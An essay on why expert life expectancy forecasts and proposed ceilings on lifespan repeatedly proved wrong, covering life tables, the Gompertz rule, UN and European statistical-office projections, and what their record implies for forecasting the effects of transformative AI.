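# Why expert longevity forecasts kept missing, and what that implies for forecasting transformative AI

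## How life expectancy is forecast, and what is meant by transformative AI

Life expectancy is the average length of life that a population's death rates imply. Governments forecast it decades ahead because pensions and health care depend on it. Their forecasters have good data, since rich countries register nearly every death, and life expectancy changes fairly smoothly. *Overview and Discussion of the Social Security Mortality Projections* (Wilmoth, 2005) reports that American life expectancy at birth rose by almost 29 years between 1900 and 2000, from 47.7 to 76.6. For most of the twentieth century, official forecasters expected the rise to level off soon, but it continued past their forecasts. After about 2010, some of them overestimated the improvement instead. The UK Government Actuary's Department reports that official assumptions were too low for years, then too optimistic even before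 Covid-19. People who now forecast the arrival and effects of powerful AI have a shorter and rougher record to work from, so it is useful to know why experts went wrong on what looks like an easier problem.

### Death rates and the life table

Demographers calculate life expectancy from the death rate at each age. The death rate at 70, for example, is the number of people who died aged 70 in a given year divided by the number of 70-year-olds alive in the middle of that year. They use these rates to build a life table, which follows 100,000 imaginary newborns. They apply the death rate for age 0, after a small adjustment that makes it a probability of dying within the year, and count the survivors. They then apply the rate for age 1 to those survivors, and so on until nobody is left. Life expectancy at birth is the total number of years these people lived, divided by 100,000.

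Life expectancy depends on which death rates are used to calculate it. Period life expectancy uses the rates of a single calendar year for every age. It is the average length of life of hypothetical people who lived their whole lives at that year's rates. Cohort life expectancy is calculated for people born in the same year, using the death rate for each age from the year in which they are that age, so the rate for age 27 comes from the year in which they are 27.

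Suppose that 5 in every 100 people aged 80 now die within a year, and that this rate falls by 1.1% a year. A woman of 26 will turn 80 in 54 years, when the rate will be about 2.8 in 100. The period calculation uses 5 for her and the cohort calculation uses 2.8, and the two differ similarly at every other age ahead of her. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published both calculations in a May 2026 bulletin. A woman aged 26 can expect to live another 58.0 years on the period measure and 62.6 on the cohort measure. For a girl born in 2024 the figures are 83.3 and 90.2, and for a boy 79.4 and 86.9.

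Nearly seven years of that girl's expected life are therefore a forecast. If death rates fall more slowly than the ONS thinks likely, her life expectancy is 87.1 years instead of 90.2, and if they fall faster it is 94.0. Reading a period figure as a prediction for today's babies is a large mistake. In a January 2023 guide, the ONS put the gap between the two measures at about 8 to 10 years for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000. Official tables for past years mostly use the period measure because it needs no guess about the future, and "life expectancy" without an adjective normally means the period kind. Best-practice life expectancy, the highest national figure in the world in a given year, is also normally a period measure.

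### Three ways to forecast

Most forecasters project death rates age by age and then run a life table for each future year. They differ in how they project the rates. Booth and Tickle (2008), in *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*, sort the methods into extrapolation, expectation and explanation.

Extrapolation means measuring how fast death rates fell over a past period, called the base period, and assuming they will keep falling at that pace. The yearly percentage fall in the death rate at a given age is the mortality improvement rate. The simplest version extends the trend at each age separately, while the widely used Lee–Carter model ties all ages to one trend over time. Extrapolation still requires judgment, because the forecaster has to choose the base period. In Wilmoth's American figures, death rates above age 65 fell by 0.56% a year between 1900 and 1950 and by 0.91% a year between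 1950 and 2000. Under age 15, the yearly fall slowed from 3.56% to 2.90%. The improvement rate also depends on how it is calculated. For the over-65s, a line fitted through all the years from 1950 to 2000 gives a rate of 0.98%. A line joining only the first and last years gives 0.84%, because death rates at the highest ages barely fell in the 1990s. The expert panel on which Wilmoth sat found no good reason to prefer either, so it took the average.

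Up to its 2020-based projections, the ONS used data from 1961 onwards. For the next set it moved to a rolling 50-year base period, on the advice of experts who thought older data were a poor guide. Whichever base period is used, a break in the trend can throw off an extrapolation, as with the stagnation of Australian mortality in the 1960s.

In the second method, experts choose a target value or rate for some future date and adjust the forecast to approach it. Britain currently uses this method. The ONS explained in April 2026 that improvement rates start from estimates from a statistical model and converge on 1.1% a year by the 25th year, for everyone up to age 90. Half of the convergence happens by the ninth year. The 1.1% figure is based on historical analysis, a questionnaire sent to a panel of demographers, and a meeting with them.

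A ceiling is a maximum that the forecaster assumes life expectancy will never pass, and it can sit inside a formula without anyone stating it as an age. British actuaries used to multiply today's death rate at age x by a reduction factor for t years ahead:

RF(x, t) = a(x) + [1 − a(x)] × [1 − fₙ(x)]^(t/n)

Here a(x) is the share of today's death rate that will never go away, and fₙ(x) is the fraction of the total fall that happens in the first n years. If a = 0.5 and 60% of the fall happens in the first 20 years, the death rate is 70% of today's after 20 years, 58% after 40, and never below 50%. A lower limit on the death rate at every age also puts an upper limit on life expectancy. The US Society of Actuaries used a similar formula with a set to zero, which removes both limits.

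Booth and Tickle criticize this whole family of methods, calling expert expectations "invariably conservative" about falling mortality, often because the experts believe in a limit to life. Expectations also lag behind events. William Ascher, who studied forecasting records in the 1970s, used the term "assumption drag" for keeping an assumption after the data no longer fit it. Averaging the views of several experts may not fix this, since they share the same information and tend to want to agree.

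The third method, explanation, projects deaths from heart disease, cancer and other causes separately, then adds the results. This suits diseases with a known, measurable driver, such as smoking for lung cancer. For other diseases, forecasters have to use judgement to choose a rate for each cause. They also have to judge how the causes are linked, since someone who survives a heart attack will later die of something else. Wilmoth points out that nobody has a sound model of those links.

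He also describes a slowdown that the method produces by itself. If two causes each account for half of all deaths, and deaths from one fall by 2% a year while deaths from the other stay constant, total mortality falls by 1% a year at first. After 50 years, with both trends unchanged, the shrinking cause accounts for only about a quarter of deaths, and total mortality is falling by about half a percent a year.

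### From death rates to years of life

A simple rule connects falls in death rates to gains in life expectancy. Adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age, a regularity that Benjamin Gompertz published in 1825:

m(x) = α e^(βx)

The slope β is about 0.10 in rich countries, so the death rate goes up by about 10% with each year of age and doubles about every seven years. Now cut every death rate by 1%. Because 0.99 equals e^(−0.01005), the new rate at age x is

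0.99 × α e^(βx) = α e^(β(x − 0.1))

If death rates rise by 10% with each year of age, a 1% fall at every age gives a person of 70 the death rate that used to belong to someone aged 69.9. People now reach each death rate a tenth of a year later, and since few people in a rich country die young, the average age at death rises by nearly as much. Another 1% fall the next year adds another tenth to life expectancy. In general, the yearly gain is about the yearly percentage fall in death rates divided by the percentage by which they rise with each year of age. Here that is 1% divided by 10%, or 0.1 year of life per calendar year.

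Væth, Skriver and Støvring (2018), in *The impact of proportional changes in age-specific mortality on life expectancy*, proved the relationship and tested it on data for Swedish women. At 2010 to 2014 death rates, a 1% fall in mortality adds about 0.085 year to remaining life expectancy at age 30. The approximation is accurate even for very large changes. Halving all death rates would raise a 30-year-old's remaining life expectancy from 54.17 years to 59.98, and the approximation gives 60.00.

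*How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy* (Vaupel, 1985) shows that if death rates fall by a steady percentage each year, life expectancy rises by about the same number of years in every century. A 1% yearly fall adds about 12.5 years per century with a slope of 0.08, and 8.4 with a slope of 0.12. Anyone who forecasts a plateau therefore has to assume that the fall in death rates will slow down or stop, at least at the ages where most people die.

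The rule is less accurate in some conditions. Where many children die, a fall in death rates adds more to life expectancy. For Swedish women in 1910–1914, each 1% fall added about 0.15 year, measured from age 10. The gain is smaller for older people, about 0.064 year at age 70 in the recent Swedish data. Death rates also rise more slowly than the Gompertz curve after age 75 or 80, as Wilmoth notes in *In Search of Limits*. And the rule assumes equal percentage falls at all ages, which forecasters seldom do. The ONS reduces its assumed 1.1% fall to zero between ages 90 and 110, and UK women in its projection gain about 0.09 year per calendar year between 2049 and 2074, compared with 0.11 under the rule.

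Forecasts that start from lives saved, as those about new medicines often do, can overstate the gain in life expectancy because people saved from death may be frailer than others their age. In Vaupel's simplest example, they have half the usual years left, which halves the gain. In his more detailed model, even very unequal frailty reduces the gain by less than a third.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. If an agency forecast a life expectancy of 80 years and the outcome was 82.5, the error is −2.5 years, and the negative sign means the forecast was too low. The horizon is the number of years between when a forecast is made and the year it refers to. The average of the signed errors measures bias, and the average of their absolute values measures the typical size of a miss. A forecaster who misses widely in both directions can have almost no bias.

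Forecasts become much less accurate at longer horizons. A panel of the US National Research Council scored old United Nations and World Bank forecasts in *The Accuracy of Past Projections*. Forecasts of a country's total population were off by less than 5% on average at five years and by 17% at 30 years. Life expectancy forecasts were too low in most regions. The exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where AIDS was spreading and 20-year forecasts were almost five years too high.

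Interval coverage is how often the outcome falls inside the range a forecaster gave. If the forecaster gave each range an 80% chance of containing the outcome, about eight in ten should contain it. If only five in ten do, the forecaster was too confident. Many official ranges have no stated probability. The ONS publishes high and low variants with long-term improvement rates of 1.9% and 0.5%, and says that these illustrate sensitivity and are not upper and lower limits. One can count how often outcomes fall between such variants, but the ONS gave no probability to compare that count with.

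Agencies are equally careful about the word "forecast". The ONS wrote in April 2026 that its national population projections "are not forecasts". A projection in this sense works out what follows if certain assumptions hold, so only an arithmetic error can make it wrong. But users need a number to plan with, so they treat the projection as a prediction. The British government, for example, uses life expectancy figures in setting the State Pension age. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, reject the distinction. They argue that an agency could publish any number of projections but publishes only a few, with one in the middle, and must have picked that one because it thought it the most likely. This argument is convincing, so it is fair to score a principal projection as a forecast.

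### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, regardless of how it works. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described it more loosely as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

Forecasts about transformative AI are of two easily confused kinds. Capability forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, such as pass a given test or perform any task a human can. Effect forecasts are about how AI will change the world, for instance its effect on deaths, economic growth or jobs. One summary table in Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* includes both kinds.

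One row reports that surveyed AI researchers gave about a 50% chance by 2060, and a footnote explains that they were asked about human-level machine intelligence, which is a capability. Another row is about whether the world economy will grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, which is an effect.

An AI capability can arrive well before its effects. A system may be able to design a drug years before the drug has passed its trials and reached enough patients to change a national death rate, and it may be able to do a job long before employers give it that job. So a forecaster can be right about the capability and badly wrong about the effect.

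Official life expectancy forecasts predict death rates, usually without specifying which medicines or habits will lower them. Because they forecast effects rather than the causes behind them, their record is more relevant to forecasts of AI's effects than to forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do.

Many effect forecasts about AI are also conditional, meaning they apply only if a stated scenario comes about. For example, a forecast might be that growth will reach a certain rate if AI can do nearly all research by a certain year. Nobody can score such a forecast until the condition is met, and if it never is, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

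## Ceilings on human life expectancy proposed since 1928

In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, estimated the highest life expectancy a population could reach. He chose the lowest death rate he thought possible for each age group "in the light of present knowledge" and used a life table to calculate the resulting life expectancy. It came to 64.75 years for both men and women, well above the American life expectancy of about 57 at the time. But non-Maori women in New Zealand, a country for which Dublin had no data, had already exceeded that limit in 1921, with a life expectancy of 65.93 years.

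Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, pointed this out and compared later ceilings with the highest national life expectancy for women. By 2002 that record had passed every ceiling from Dublin's to one published in 1990, on average five years after the ceiling's publication. This is a demanding test, because it uses the longer-lived sex in the longest-lived country. But Dublin's ceiling was also too low for the American population as a whole, whose life expectancy was nearly 12 years above it by 2000.

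### Two ceilings at 85

James Fries, a Stanford physician, proposed a ceiling of 85 in 1980. People who have reached old age can expect to die at a later age than newborns, because they have survived the risks of earlier life. This gap narrows as death rates at young ages fall. Fries extended American trends in expected age at death for people of several ages and found that the lines met at about 85 in around 2045. He took this meeting point as the natural average length of life and assumed that the rise would end there. Wilmoth objects that the data give no reason to think the rise would stop where the lines meet, and that the lines could equally well keep getting closer without ever meeting, with or without an upper limit.

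Japanese women had a life expectancy of almost 85 when Oeppen and Vaupel published in May 2002, and they passed 85 that year. Fries was forecasting for the whole American population, men included, whose life expectancy is still well below 85, so his forecast as he made it has not yet failed. But a biological limit should also hold in Japan, and anyone defending 85 now has to argue that women have a higher limit than men.

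Jay Olshansky and colleagues arrived at a similar figure in 1990 by asking how far death rates would have to fall to produce a given life expectancy. They judged it implausible that rates would fall enough to raise life expectancy beyond 85. They also wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without major breakthroughs in slowing aging itself. Japanese women passed that mark in 1996 without any such breakthrough.

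Other researchers calculated limits by assuming that some causes of death could be eliminated. The French demographer Jean Bourgeois-Pichat separated deaths from outside causes, such as infections and accidents, from deaths due to the body's own decline. He treated the outside causes as preventable and calculated how long people would live without them. By 2000, Norwegians had already outlived his 1978 limits for Norway, according to the National Research Council's *Mortality* (2000). Wilmoth doubts that the two kinds of death can be separated. Deaths from infections and accidents also rise with age as the body weakens, and death rates from supposedly internal causes vary widely between countries and decades.

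Some ceilings were barely above the life expectancies people had already reached. In 1989, Ansley Coale and Guang Guo extrapolated recent gains and put the limit for men at between 76.1 and 77.8 years. Japanese men had a life expectancy of 76.4 years in 1990–1995.

### The argument for a ceiling

These researchers had a serious argument for a ceiling, since most of the gain in life expectancy before 1950 came from saving infants, children and young adults. A child who survives diphtheria may gain 60 years or more, whereas an 80-year-old who survives a heart attack gains far fewer. Once nearly everyone reaches old age, a country cannot repeat those large gains.

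Under the Gompertz rule, death rates rise by about 10% with each year of age, so curing any single disease would now add little to life expectancy. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths at every age, curing it completely would give everyone the death rate of someone 2.9 years younger. Life expectancy would then rise by about 2.9 years, or less if the people saved are frailer than others their age.

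The same rule gives the fall in death rates that a ten-year gain requires. People must reach each death rate ten years later than they do now, so every rate has to be multiplied by

e^(−0.10 × 10) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

That is a fall of about 63% at all ages, which takes about 50 years if death rates fall by 2% a year and about a century if they fall by 1%. Olshansky and colleagues used actual American death rates and found that raising life expectancy to 85, roughly ten years above the American level of the time, required a 55% fall at all ages. Their figure is a little lower than the rule's, partly because some Americans still died young, and preventing those deaths adds more years. At 2% a year, a 55% fall takes about 40 years.

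However, this arithmetic produces a ceiling only if death rates stop falling. In 2001 Olshansky and colleagues argued that equal gains in life expectancy require ever larger cuts in mortality. That is true if the cuts are measured against today's rates, since 10 extra years require a total cut of 63%, 20 require 86% and 30 require 95%. But as Oeppen and Vaupel replied, the required cut is the same each year if it is measured against the previous year's rates, at least in countries where people already live long.

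The American demographer Ronald Lee tested both claims on Sweden in a chapter of Bengtsson and Keilman's *Old and New Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2019). He calculated how fast the death rate at each age had fallen on average between 1861 and 1961, then simulated 200 years in which each rate fell from its 1861 level at that constant pace. Simulated life expectancy rose quickly, then slowed, and in the last 50 years followed nearly a straight line. So returns did diminish while infant and child deaths were disappearing, but this largely ended once those deaths were rare.

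Death rates at the time also seemed to support the argument. American rates hardly fell between about 1954 and 1968, especially for men, and the decline slowed in most rich countries in the same years. Wilmoth cites an explanation by Eileen Crimmins, who studied the American figures by cause of death. Antibiotics and sulfa drugs had cut deaths from infections very quickly in the 1940s, and by the mid-1950s they could cut them little further. After 1968 deaths from heart disease and stroke began to fall fast, thanks to changes in smoking and diet and better treatment of high blood pressure. A forecaster in 1965 could see that the earlier gains had ended, but not where the next ones would come from.

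Belief in a ceiling affected policy as well as forecasts. If old-age mortality cannot fall, governments need not plan for a faster-growing elderly population. *The Remarkable Improvements in Survival at Older Ages* notes that, on this view, medical research on extending old people's lives is also a waste of money.

### The best-practice line

Oeppen and Vaupel's own evidence against a ceiling was the highest national life expectancy among women in each year from 1840 to 2000. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2000. A straight line fitted to these figures rises by 0.243 years per calendar year, or almost three months, and accounts for 99.2% of the variation. For men the slope is 0.222.

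Oeppen and Vaupel argued that if life expectancy were near its maximum, the record should be rising more slowly, and it had not slowed. They attributed the plateaus in individual countries to leaders falling behind and latecomers catching up. The source of the gains had also changed, and after 1950 they came mostly from lower mortality among people over 65. Japanese women aged 65 could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by the start of this century.

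In a companion article, Oeppen and Vaupel calculated that record life expectancy would be 97.5 in 2050 if its long-term trend continued, and they expected it to reach 100 in about six decades. They called this one reasonable scenario, but also said that official forecasters should base their central forecast on the trend. Lee extends the trend further and gets about 108 for women at the end of the century.

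Whether the record really follows a single straight line is doubtful. Jacques Vallin and France Meslé argued in 2009 that it consists of several segments with different slopes, corresponding to different stages of progress against disease. Lee's calculations with Oeppen and Vaupel's data show the same kind of unevenness:

| Period | Women, gain per year | Men, gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1900 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
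| 1900–1950 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1950–2000 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The record for men clearly slowed after 1950. Lee fitted a curve that was free to bend, and on that curve the yearly gain for women more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925, then declined substantially. A straight line can fit a gently S-shaped series very closely, so the 99.2% fit does not establish that the rise was linear. Lee also tried a 25-year moving average and concluded that the data could support either a straight line or an S-shape.

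The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows why the line should be straight. The Swedish simulation shows that constant percentage falls in death rates do not produce one. Death rates at older ages had to start falling faster just as the gains from saving the young were running out, which is roughly what happened in the United States, Sweden, France, Canada and Japan. Lee could not explain the regularity, so he saw no reason for it to continue or to end. By the Gompertz rule, life expectancy can keep rising by 0.24 year per year only if death rates fall by about 2.4% a year, at least at the ages where most people die. That is more than twice as fast as they fell for Americans over 65 in the second half of the twentieth century.

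So the linear trend was good evidence against a ceiling of 85 years, but much weaker evidence that record life expectancy would reach 97.5 in 2050. The record has since fallen below the trend, and in 2024 Olshansky cited slower gains since 1990 when he again argued for a limit.

### Three meanings of a limit

Part of the dispute arises because researchers have used the word "limit" to mean different things. In 1997, Wilmoth distinguished three of these meanings and asked what could be learned about each from the mortality data.

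One kind of ceiling is a maximum age that nobody can survive past. If it existed, the death rate would have to rise sharply near that age, but the rise in fact slows at the highest ages. The oldest age at death in Sweden had also been rising steadily for at least 130 years, with no sign of levelling off. Some of that rise reflects population growth, since the oldest member of a larger group tends to be older. And so few people had lived past 110 that Wilmoth could not rule out a limit just beyond the observed ages.

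The Gompertz curve does not by itself guarantee a maximum age, although Fries had claimed it does. The death rate on the curve rises without limit but is never infinite, so a tiny chance of surviving another year always remains.

A limit can also mean that ages at death bunch together, which demographers call compression. As fewer people die young, more deaths fall within a narrow range of old ages. In 1975 Norman Ryder noticed that the spread of ages at death shrinks in step with rising life expectancy in a widely used set of model life tables. Extending that relationship until the spread reached zero gave a life expectancy of 85.6 years for women and 82.5 for men, close to Fries's figure. Compression did occur over the long run, but it slowed and sometimes reversed after 1950 in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Even continued compression would not imply a ceiling, because ages at death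 can bunch together while the whole range moves higher.

A ceiling on life expectancy requires a floor under the death rate at each age, which medicine and good living conditions could approach but never break through. Wilmoth thought this the most useful meaning, and he found three pieces of evidence against a floor close to current rates:

- American death rates, adjusted for age, had fallen at a fairly steady percentage pace since 1900, despite interruptions.
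- In eight European countries and Japan, death rates at ages 80 to 99 had fallen faster in recent decades than in the 1950s.
- Countries with the lowest old-age death rates were not improving noticeably more slowly than the others, as they should if they were closest to a floor.

The last point rests on a study of 27 developed countries by Väinö Kannisto and colleagues. They compared each country's death rate at ages 80 to 99 in the 1970s with its pace of improvement in the 1970s and 1980s. If death rates had a floor, progress should be slower where they were already low, producing a positive correlation. The correlation was −0.10 for men and −0.35 for women. Without Eastern Europe, where death rates were high and progress was poor, it was 0.30 for men and 0.07 for women. The figure for men only weakly suggests a floor.

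Wilmoth considered the absence of a slowdown reassuring but not conclusive, since death rates could in principle fall at a steady pace until they hit a floor. He also thought it pointless to argue about limits far beyond current experience, because no data could decide the question. For pension planning, it was enough to know that no limit was in sight. The National Research Council's panel similarly concluded three years later that if a limit exists, it is probably much higher than 85.

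### Ceilings inside the United Nations and World Bank forecasts

The United Nations used ceilings on life expectancy as working assumptions in its population projections, and it raised them when they became untenable. Before 1989, the standard maximum for projections up to 2050 was 75 years for men and 82.5 for women. Japanese men passed 75 more than half a century before 2050. The UN then raised the limits to 82.5 and 87.5, and used higher limits of 87.5 and 92.5 for occasional projections to 2150. Its assumptions in the late 1990s implied that Japanese women would not pass 87.5 until the 2050s, but they did so in 2020.

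An assumed ceiling lowers a forecast well before life expectancy reaches it. In the UN's standard schedule, life expectancy rose by half a year per calendar year until it reached 60 for men and 65 for women. The gains then shrank gradually to 0.08 year per year, a third of the slope of the best-practice line, once men reached 77.5 and women 82.5. The World Bank fitted each country's recent progress to an S-shaped curve that flattened towards a maximum. Around 1990 it raised that maximum to 83.3 for men and 90 for women. The National Research Council panel found that forecasters had underestimated the gains in industrial countries, and suggested that the ceilings were the cause because they largely determined the projected pace. Several national statistical offices in Europe built similar plateaus into their forecasts.

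Ceilings mattered less for the world as a whole, because most countries were far below them. *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman 1998) compares projections the UN made between 1951 and 1988 with its 1994 estimates of the actual figures. The table shows successive projections of world life expectancy in 1985–1990, which turned out to be 63.0 years. The UN sometimes issued a second projection from the same starting year.

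| Starting year of projection | Projected for 1985–1990 | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 62.5 | −0.5 |
| 1970 | 60.7 | −2.3 |
| 1975, first | 61.0 | −2.0 |
| 1975, second | 60.8 | −2.2 |
| 1980, first | 60.4 | −2.6 |
| 1980, second | 61.1 | −1.9 |
| 1985, first | 61.5 | −1.5 |
| 1985, second | 63.9 | +0.9 |

The oldest projection came closest, but only because two errors mostly cancelled out. It began 2.8 years too low in 1965–1970 and then assumed a gain of 9.4 years over the next two decades, but the real gain was 7.1. In the last two rows, the UN went from 1.5 years too low to almost a year too high within about two years, for a period that had already begun. Much of the error came from measuring current mortality, especially in countries that did not reliably register deaths. In the late 1950s the UN also expected world death rates to fall far more slowly than they did. It projected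 that 1.7% of the population would die each year from 1975 onwards, which was 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points too high.

The Soviet Union was the main exception. Keilman found that UN projections of its yearly death rate were too low by an average of 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people, and that they included too many people over 65. The largest errors were in projections starting from 1950 and 1960. Soviet life expectancy had caught up with the American figure in the early 1960s, so continued progress was a natural assumption. Russian and French demographers, whose work the Population Reference Bureau summarized, later dated the start of the decline in life expectancy to that same period. Between 1970 and 1985 life expectancy stagnated, and for men it fell. The UN had assumed that the country would keep following the path of richer countries, and poor data hid the fact that it had stopped doing so.

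The Soviet case, like the African forecasts that missed AIDS, shows that forecasts of steady progress can also be badly wrong. Averages over all countries hide these errors. The National Research Council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000) gives an average error of only +0.5 year for life expectancy forecasts 25 years ahead, because forecasts that were too high for some countries offset forecasts that were too low for others. Regardless of direction, the average error was 4.3 years. The life expectancy figures for the starting date were already off by an average of 1.8 years.

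The UN gave users little warning of such misses. It published high, medium and low assumptions for births but only one for deaths, so the range between its variants reflected no uncertainty about mortality. Keilman recommended adding several mortality assumptions. The omission mattered little for forecasts of total population but a great deal for forecasts of the number of old people. In the panel's simulation of a developing country with a life expectancy of about 70, forecasting life expectancy five or six years too low makes the total population forecast only 3% too low after 30 years, but the forecast of people over 65 is 15% too low and that of people over 75 is 24% too low.

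## European statistical offices that projected a plateau, 1970 to 2000

In 1979 INSEE, the French statistical office, projected that life expectancy for men and women together would rise to 73.8 years by 2000 and stop there. It had reached 74.1 by the end of 1979. Pison (2018), in *1968-2018*, compares this forecast with earlier and later ones. In 1970 INSEE had assumed that the slow gains of the 1960s would continue and then shrink. In 1986 it predicted faster gains but still an eventual plateau, which life expectancy passed in 1997. By its 1995 forecast INSEE had abandoned the idea of a ceiling.

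Other offices produced a plateau without naming a maximum. They let death rates fall for some years and then held them constant, which also fixes life expectancy from that year on. Keilman, in *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy* (2018), gives the dates for five countries:

| Country | Forecast made in | Death rates constant after |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1990 | 2015 |
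| Norway | 1990 | 2010 |
| Sweden | 1994 | 2025 |
| Netherlands | 1995 | 2010 |
| Denmark | 1997 | 2012 |

### From constant death rates to targets

In a chapter of Bengtsson and Keilman, Helge Brunborg of Statistics Norway describes how his office changed its method of forecasting mortality. In 1969 it assumed that death rates would stay at their latest level for the whole forecast. In 1977 and 1979 it cut them once, by 2% and 3% respectively, and then held them constant until 2010. In 1982 it assumed that every rate would fall by 1% a year for ten years and then stay constant. The office made most of these changes because it kept forecasting too many deaths. Brunborg is surprised that the changes took so long, since Norwegian mortality had been falling almost without a break since the 1820s.

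From 1993 the office chose a life expectancy for 2050 and worked backwards from it. In the 1999 version, the probability of dying at each age, q, changes every year by a proportion r, and r itself shrinks by a constant factor β:

r(t) = β × r(t − 1)

q(t) = q(t − 1) × [1 + r(t)]

The starting value of r is the average yearly change at that age between 1965 and 1998. The forecasters adjusted β in a spreadsheet until life expectancy in 2050 matched the target. For men the target was 80 years, which required a β of 0.982. Compounded over 51 years, this leaves 40% of the original rate of decline. For women the target was 84.5 years, and the final rate of decline was 32% of the original.

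The office also set low and high targets of 77 and 83 for men. The high target required a β of 1.005, so it was not much more than a continuation of the 1965–1998 trend.

Brunborg says "there is no theory or profound thinking" behind the targets. The office compared them with Norway's gains over the previous 50 years, the UN's projection for Norway and the latest Swedish projection, and concluded that they were perhaps slightly conservative. But the UN had its own upper limits and Statistics Sweden was also slowing its trends by hand, so their agreement with the Norwegian targets was weak evidence that the targets were sound.

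Statistics Finland also chose a target life expectancy and slowed the projected gains to reach it. Finland's Social Insurance Institution instead estimated how fast mortality had declined and assumed the decline would gradually slow. The statistician Juha Alho, who describes both methods in the same volume, considers that assumption "far from self-evident". He had already tested it on American data, where it made forecasts less accurate than extending the trend did.

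Statistics Sweden's projection for 2000–2050 started from the 1990s rates of mortality decline, about 1.5% a year at most ages, and reduced them on a fixed schedule. For men it kept the full rate until 2014, then used 75% of it from 2018 and 50% from 2043. For women each cut came five years earlier. The projected life expectancy in 2050 was 82.6 years for men and 86.5 for women. The office calculated that continuing the 1990s trend would give 86.1 and 89.0, so the cuts lowered the projection by 3.5 years for men and 2.5 for women.

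Hans Lundström, who wrote up the Swedish assumptions, gives several reasons for the cuts. Middle-aged Swedish women smoked more than older women and would carry the damage into old age. Most of the recent fall in mortality came from heart disease, which Lundström expected to make up a smaller share of deaths by the 2030s, so he expected the slowdown that Wilmoth describes. These arguments are reasonable, although the second holds only if progress against other diseases does not speed up. Lundström also argues that uncertainty grows with time. That is a good reason to publish a wider range, but it does not make slow progress more likely than fast progress.

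Lundström also collected other countries' forecasts, which differed far more than the countries' actual life expectancies did. Danish men had a life expectancy of 73.4 years in 2000, 3.7 years less than Swedish men. The Danish office projected that it would stay at 73.5 from 2010 to 2050, which put Danish men 9.1 years behind Swedish men by 2050. The Italian office projected that men's life expectancy would stop rising in 2020, at 78.3. The French and Belgian offices started from lower levels than the Italian office but projected about 82 in 2050. Old-age mortality in Denmark had been stagnating, so the Danish office had some grounds for caution, but the projected nine-year gap reflects the two offices' methods more than the health of Danes and Swedes.

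### How far the forecasts fell short

*Empirical errors and predicted errors in fertility, mortality and migration forecasts* (Keilman and Pham, 2004) compared forecasts made since 1950 by statistical agencies in 14 European countries with the outcomes. According to the introduction to Bengtsson and Keilman, forecasts of life expectancy ten years ahead were too low by an average of 1.0 to 1.3 years, and forecasts twenty years ahead by 3.2 to 3.4 years.

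The twenty-year error is large, given that life expectancy for Swedish men rose by an average of 0.16 year per calendar year in the second half of the twentieth century. At that rate, a forecast that assumed no progress would have been 3.2 years too low after two decades. The error also nearly tripled as the horizon doubled, as one would expect if forecasters let death rates fall for about a decade and then held them constant.

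Successive forecasts of male life expectancy in 2000 show the same bias. Keilman compared the forecasts of six countries' statistical offices. In the early 1970s the offices expected between 70 and 72 years, and by the late 1990s they expected about 76.

As with the UN's projections, these errors had little effect on forecasts of total population, which may be one reason the offices were slow to correct them. Gleditsch, Rogne and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy of Statistics Norway's national population projections*, found that Norwegian errors in births and deaths were small compared with those in net migration. Forecasts of the number of very old people depend on the ages at which mortality falls as well as on life expectancy. Statistics Norway used the same life expectancy targets in 1996 and 1999, but in 1999 it assumed that mortality would fall more slowly at the highest ages. This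 reduced the number of people over 90 projected for 2050 in the high alternative from 150,000 to 100,000.

Pension systems that use life expectancy to set payments are exposed to the same problem. In Sweden's reformed system, the state divides a worker's account at retirement by a factor based on remaining life expectancy. The economist Edward Palmer explains that Sweden calculates this factor from current death rates, without a forecast, and updates it every year. Current death rates understate how long pensioners will live, so the system automatically raises pensions and accounts by less if its liabilities exceed its assets. Latvia instead uses a forecast for each birth cohort, which a committee of demographers and actuaries reviews.

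### Norwegian men in 2050

In 1993, Statistics Norway forecast that male life expectancy would be 79 in 2050. By June 2018 it had raised that forecast to 87, and Norwegian men had already reached 81. Over the same period it raised its 2050 forecast for women from 84.5 to 89. Its *National population projections* gives a registered figure of 84.85 for women in 2025, so they too have passed the 1993 forecast for 2050.

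Keilman thought the 2018 figure was still too low. He extended a straight line through the successive forecasts for 2050 and arrived at 97. He thought that was a bit high, but expected the true value to be closer to 97 than to 87, which means above 92.

The forecasts have since gone down. Statistics Norway (2024) projected a male life expectancy of 86.0 years in 2050. The newest projection, in *Nasjonale befolkningsframskrivinger 2026* (Tømmerås, Thomas and colleagues, June 2026), is 85.8, with a low alternative of 83.5 and a high one of 87.9. To pass 92 by 2050, male life expectancy would have to rise by about 0.4 years a year from its 2025 level of 81.8. By the Gompertz rule, this would require death rates to fall by about 4% a year at all ages for 25 years. Among Swedish men between early middle age and 80, they fell by about 2% a year after 1975, a period of rapid progress. Keilman's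 guess now looks much too high.

He probably mistook a series of corrections for a trend. The Norwegian forecasts had risen so steeply because the office was removing its constant death rates and low targets, which it could do only once. *Increasing life expectancy and the growing elderly population* (Brunborg, 2012) reports that by 2012 the office had switched to the Lee–Carter method, which extends the past trend without a target.

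The Norwegian office still uses some judgement. Life expectancy in Norway has risen faster for men than for women for decades, and if both trends continued, men would soon outlive women. Tømmerås and colleagues consider this unlikely, because men caught up largely by giving up smoking earlier than women did. They therefore adjusted the projection so that women still live about two years longer than men in 2060.

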